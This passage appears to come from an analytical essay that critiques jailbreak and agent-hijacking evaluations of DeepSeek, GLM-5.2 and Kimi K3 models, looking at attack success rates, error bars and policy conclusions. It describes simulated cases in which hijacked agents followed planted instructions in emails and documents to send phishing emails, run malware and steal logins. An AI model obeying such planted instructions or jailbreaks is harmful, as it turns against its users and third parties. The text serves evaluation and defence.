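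Cisco's figure does not appear in the US government's announcement of its own DeepSeek test, or in four later government assessments of Chinese models. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites one of those four, an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro that includes results on capability and cost but no attack success rate.

### Did cheap training weaken R1's safety?

SecurityWeek repeated Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's inexpensive training methods may have compromised its safety mechanisms. Cisco named reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation (in which the model checks its own intermediate steps) and distillation (in which a large model trains a smaller one).

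The results are not clear evidence against any of the cheaper training methods. Only two of the six models were reasoning models, R1 and o1-preview, and they had the highest and lowest ASRs. Attacks on Llama 3.1, which was not a reasoning model, succeeded on only two fewer prompts than attacks on R1. The six models also differed in size, developer and the effort spent on safety, so no comparison among them could isolate the effect of one training method. A proper test would start with two copies of the same model, train only one with the cheaper methods, give both the same safety training and then attack both.

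A reader commenting on Cisco's post suggested more simply that DeepSeek put little or no emphasis on safety. CSIS gave a political explanation, that protections were sacrificed because the Chinese Communist Party wanted speed. A score of 50 out of 50 is compatible with all three explanations.

### The US government's test of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its own evaluation on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

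The announcement has two results on attacks, both for R1-0528, which it calls DeepSeek's most secure model:

- **Jailbreaking.** With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests. The figure for the American reference models was 8%.
- **Agent hijacking.** Agents that ran on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

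Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the same announcement that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI was more careful in the full report. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's warning that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". CAISI called the results preliminary and wrote that including a model was not a claim that it was superior "on any specific task or in general".

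The announcement doesn't give the number of requests, name the jailbreak, describe the judge or include error bars. According to the press report *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), DeepSeek's models complied in 95% to 100% of jailbreak tests and American models in 5% to 12%. The official figure of 94% is just below DeepSeek's range, so the two accounts may use different measures or sets of requests.

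### What 94% against 8% supports

Even without knowing the counts, sampling error is a poor explanation for a gap this large. If the test had only ten requests, and the attack succeeded on nine of them against one model and one against the other, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.001. With 28 and 2 successes out of 30, Newcombe's 95% interval for the gap would run from 66 to 93 percentage points. Near-duplicate requests would widen the interval, but the duplication would have to be extreme to bring it near zero.

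Judging errors are also unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose half of R1-0528's apparent successes were false alarms, while the judge missed half of the real successes against the American models. The corrected rates would be 47% and 16%, so DeepSeek's model would still be far more vulnerable. The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. It is also unclear from the word "responded" whether the judge required useful help or merely the absence of a refusal.

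The choice of attack limits the claim more. Developers can train their models to resist a public jailbreak, so 8% may be far below what a determined attacker would achieve against the same American models. NIST had made this point earlier about agent hijacking. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but the ASR rose sharply once testers developed new attacks for that model. If the American developers had prepared for the common technique and DeepSeek had not, the 86-point gap partly measures that preparation. The gap is still a real difference in safety against amateur attackers, but it is a poor guide to how the models would compare under tailored attacks.

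NIST describes DeepSeek's models in a heading as far more susceptible than "U.S. models", but all four American models in the comparison came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison included no Meta model, although Meta's Llama 3.1 had come within two prompts of R1 in Cisco's test. The 8% is therefore an estimate for those four models, and a different selection could have given a much higher figure.

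CAISI's choice of DeepSeek's most secure model favoured DeepSeek. If CAISI picked R1-0528 because it had the lowest attack success rate in the same test, its measured rate was probably slightly too low by chance, and the true gap between it and the American models would be larger.

Testing a model also differs from testing a product. Ticong wrote that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI must have used those two through their developers' services, which can include filters outside the model. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between a commercial service and a self-hosted model, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from the models.

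Lutnick's statement goes well beyond what the test showed. One Chinese developer cannot represent "foreign AI", and hijacking and jailbreaking pose different risks to those who rely on a model. Hijacking threatens the person or company using the agent, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the likely victims are other people. Hartford adds in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the full report contains no evidence of malicious code or backdoors. Hartford develops AI models and openly criticizes the report, but a model that is vulnerable to an attacker's instructions is indeed different from one that its developer built to cause harm.

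### The "12 times" figure

A ratio of 12 means that the American rate was at most 8.3%, since DeepSeek's cannot exceed 100%. Beyond that limit, readers can't tell from the ratio how often either model was hijacked. In the one pair of rates that Ticong gives, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models, a ratio of about nine.

The phrase "on average" is also ambiguous. Suppose one hijacking task has rates of 40% and 4%, and another has rates of 20% and 1%. The ratio of the average rates (30% to 2.5%) is 12, but the average of the two ratios (10 and 20) is 15. Publishing the rates for each task would remove the ambiguity.

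Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) repeated the number, along with a reaction that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models. Both the evaluation and Cisco's test found that models in the R1 family usually comply under a jailbreak. However, the American models in Cisco's test had ASRs from 26% to 96%, so the two tests differ on how far American models are from the R1 family.

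CAISI itself seems to have dropped the ratio. In a later post on agent hijacking, NIST described DeepSeek's models only as "more vulnerable than leading U.S. models". The ratio is also absent from CAISI's 2026 assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The vaguer wording is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on a small denominator or on how the team averaged results across tasks.

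### Error bars in later assessments

CAISI reports uncertainty more fully for capability results than for security results. The first row of the table describes the announcement of the DeepSeek test, not the full report.

| Models tested | Published | Results on attacks | Uncertainty for capability | Uncertainty for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 94% against 8%, and "12 times" | None | None |
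| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | None | None | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | None | 95% intervals for overall scores | – |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Hijacking and jailbreaking rates | 95% intervals for overall scores, standard errors for benchmarks | Standard errors for public hijacking attacks, none mentioned for jailbreaking rates |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | A description without a rate | 95% intervals | – |

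None of these publications has a 95% interval for an attack success rate.

CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an overall capability score of 800 ± 28, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. It published no results on jailbreaking or hijacking, so the assessment can't show whether DeepSeek's resistance to these attacks had improved since R1-0528. FAR.AI tested the same model that month and found that three jailbreaks nearly always worked, which suggests that resistance to known attacks had not improved much. CAISI's earlier page on Kimi K2 Thinking covers capability and censorship.

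CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives much more detail. CAISI tested agent hijacking with four malicious tasks, hiding the instructions in emails, calendar events or documents. For each of the 12 combinations, it used a development set to choose the best of 31 public attacks, then measured the attack success rate on separate test scenarios, which avoids selection bias.

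None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, so its attack success rate (ASR) was 0%. The error bars show one standard error, which is zero at 0% by the textbook formula, and the bar disappears. The capability results have the same flaw, with GPT-5.5 scoring "100.0 ± 0.0" on 30 mathematics problems. If those problems represent a wider population, the exact one-sided 95% lower bound on GPT-5.5's accuracy is 90.5%.

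A bound for the hijacking result depends on what counts as an independent observation. If each of the 12 combinations counts as one, zero successes are compatible with up to 22% of such combinations being vulnerable. But the combinations share tasks and hiding places, so there may be fewer than 12 independent observations. Counting every scenario separately would give a much lower bound, but it would treat scenarios with the same task and attack as independent.

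CAISI also used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, but covered only one task and one hiding place, with five independent runs per model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The 0% is therefore an estimate of its resistance to public attacks. CAISI (2026) was suitably cautious in describing the model as "potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models.

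The jailbreaking test used 30 malicious cyber requests and, for each model, the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Other language models judged whether each response complied fully. GLM-5.2 refused most requests, with or without a jailbreak. With only 30 requests, a single response changes the attack success rate by 3.3 percentage points, so an interval estimate would have been useful.

The description of this test does not mention a separate set of requests for choosing the jailbreak. If CAISI chose and scored the jailbreaks on the same 30 requests, the rates are too high. For example, if each of the 30 jailbreaks really succeeded 10% of the time and their results were independent, the best one would score about 22% on average.

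GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. The exact one-sided upper bound on its refusal rate for such tasks is 26%, and a model that refused one in ten would still get this result about 35% of the time. CAISI attributes the contrast to the malicious purpose stated in the 30 requests but not in the ten tasks. Either result alone would mislead a reader about the model's safeguards.

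In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a boundary result for capability. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe kind of exploit, on 0 of 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the exact upper bound on Kimi K3's success rate is 7.0%, so the gap is real, but claiming that the model never succeeds on such tasks would be too strong. About the model's safeguards, the institutes wrote only that these did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests.

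### What official guidance asks of evaluators

In January 2026 CAISI published draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March. CAISI describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. They cover three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. As of December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI news showed no final version.

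Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft practice by practice. Three of them deal with reporting:

- **Practice 3.1** covers statistical analysis and uncertainty. It distinguishes variation between repeated responses to one item from variation between items.
- **Practice 3.2** covers sharing details and data. Evaluators should consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and the draft lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.
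- **Practice 3.3** asks evaluators to qualify their claims.

If Cisco had published the result for each prompt, readers could have checked whether the six models faced the same prompts, run paired tests and seen which categories the sample covered. With transcripts, they could also have checked the judge's decisions.

The draft focuses on capability, so it fits attack tests imperfectly, though it notes that many practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The difference between capability and attack tests matters when an evaluator decides how to combine the results of several attempts, because an average suits a mathematics benchmark better than an attack. The draft acknowledges that high-stakes assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behaviour.

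The Princeton University researchers want the draft to make repeated runs a basic requirement, rather than let evaluators choose the number of trials by weighing cost against uncertainty. They tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that an agent given the same task under identical conditions often produces different outcomes. They also want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. This applies to attack tests as well, because an ASR counts a vague answer and a dangerous one equally if the judge marks both as successes.

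NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results. NIST AI 800-3, the companion report on statistical models, also focuses on benchmarks. Evaluators who test attacks therefore have to combine advice written for other kinds of tests.

### Acting on imprecise evidence

More precision is worth the extra testing only if it could change a decision. Suppose a government agency refuses to use any model with a jailbreak ASR above 20%. After 50 successes in 50 attempts, the exact interval for R1 starts at 92.9%, so testing the other 350 HarmBench requests would almost certainly not change the agency's decision. Waiting also carries a risk, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy, and NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. An agency that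 bars a model from its own devices can reverse that decision later.

The same rule, applied to every model in Cisco's test, would also exclude Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (whose interval starts at 23%). Only o1-preview, with an interval of 15% to 40%, would need more testing. An agency that used the test to exclude R1 alone would have needed another reason, such as concerns about data, and should have stated it.

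Urgency is also a weak excuse for a small test when a larger one is cheap. Cisco could have run all 400 requests for less than $400. Checking the responses by hand would have taken longer, but the delay would probably have been days.

More prompts would still leave the most important uncertainty untouched. The harm that a model adds depends roughly on

number of attempts × ASR × harm per success × share of that harm the attacker could not have caused otherwise.

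If R1's true ASR is 93% instead of 100%, the product falls by 7%. The other three quantities could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and no jailbreak test measures them. The last of the three is especially doubtful when another freely available model has an ASR of 96%. NIST is accepting comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much AI adds to what people can already do.

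An official also has to consider who produced the evidence. Cisco sells protection for AI systems, and CAISI has a national interest. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page for the centre under its new name, lists ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI [super intelligence] standards" among its tasks. But CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. These findings make it less likely that the centre publishes only what suits the government.

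Early action is therefore easiest to justify when it is limited, reversible and applied to the model that was tested, and much harder to justify when it is a lasting rule about a country's models. A ban on all Chinese models justified by the 2025 results would have covered GLM-5.2, even though no public hijacking attack succeeded against it in CAISI's test, and would have left Llama 3.1 available.
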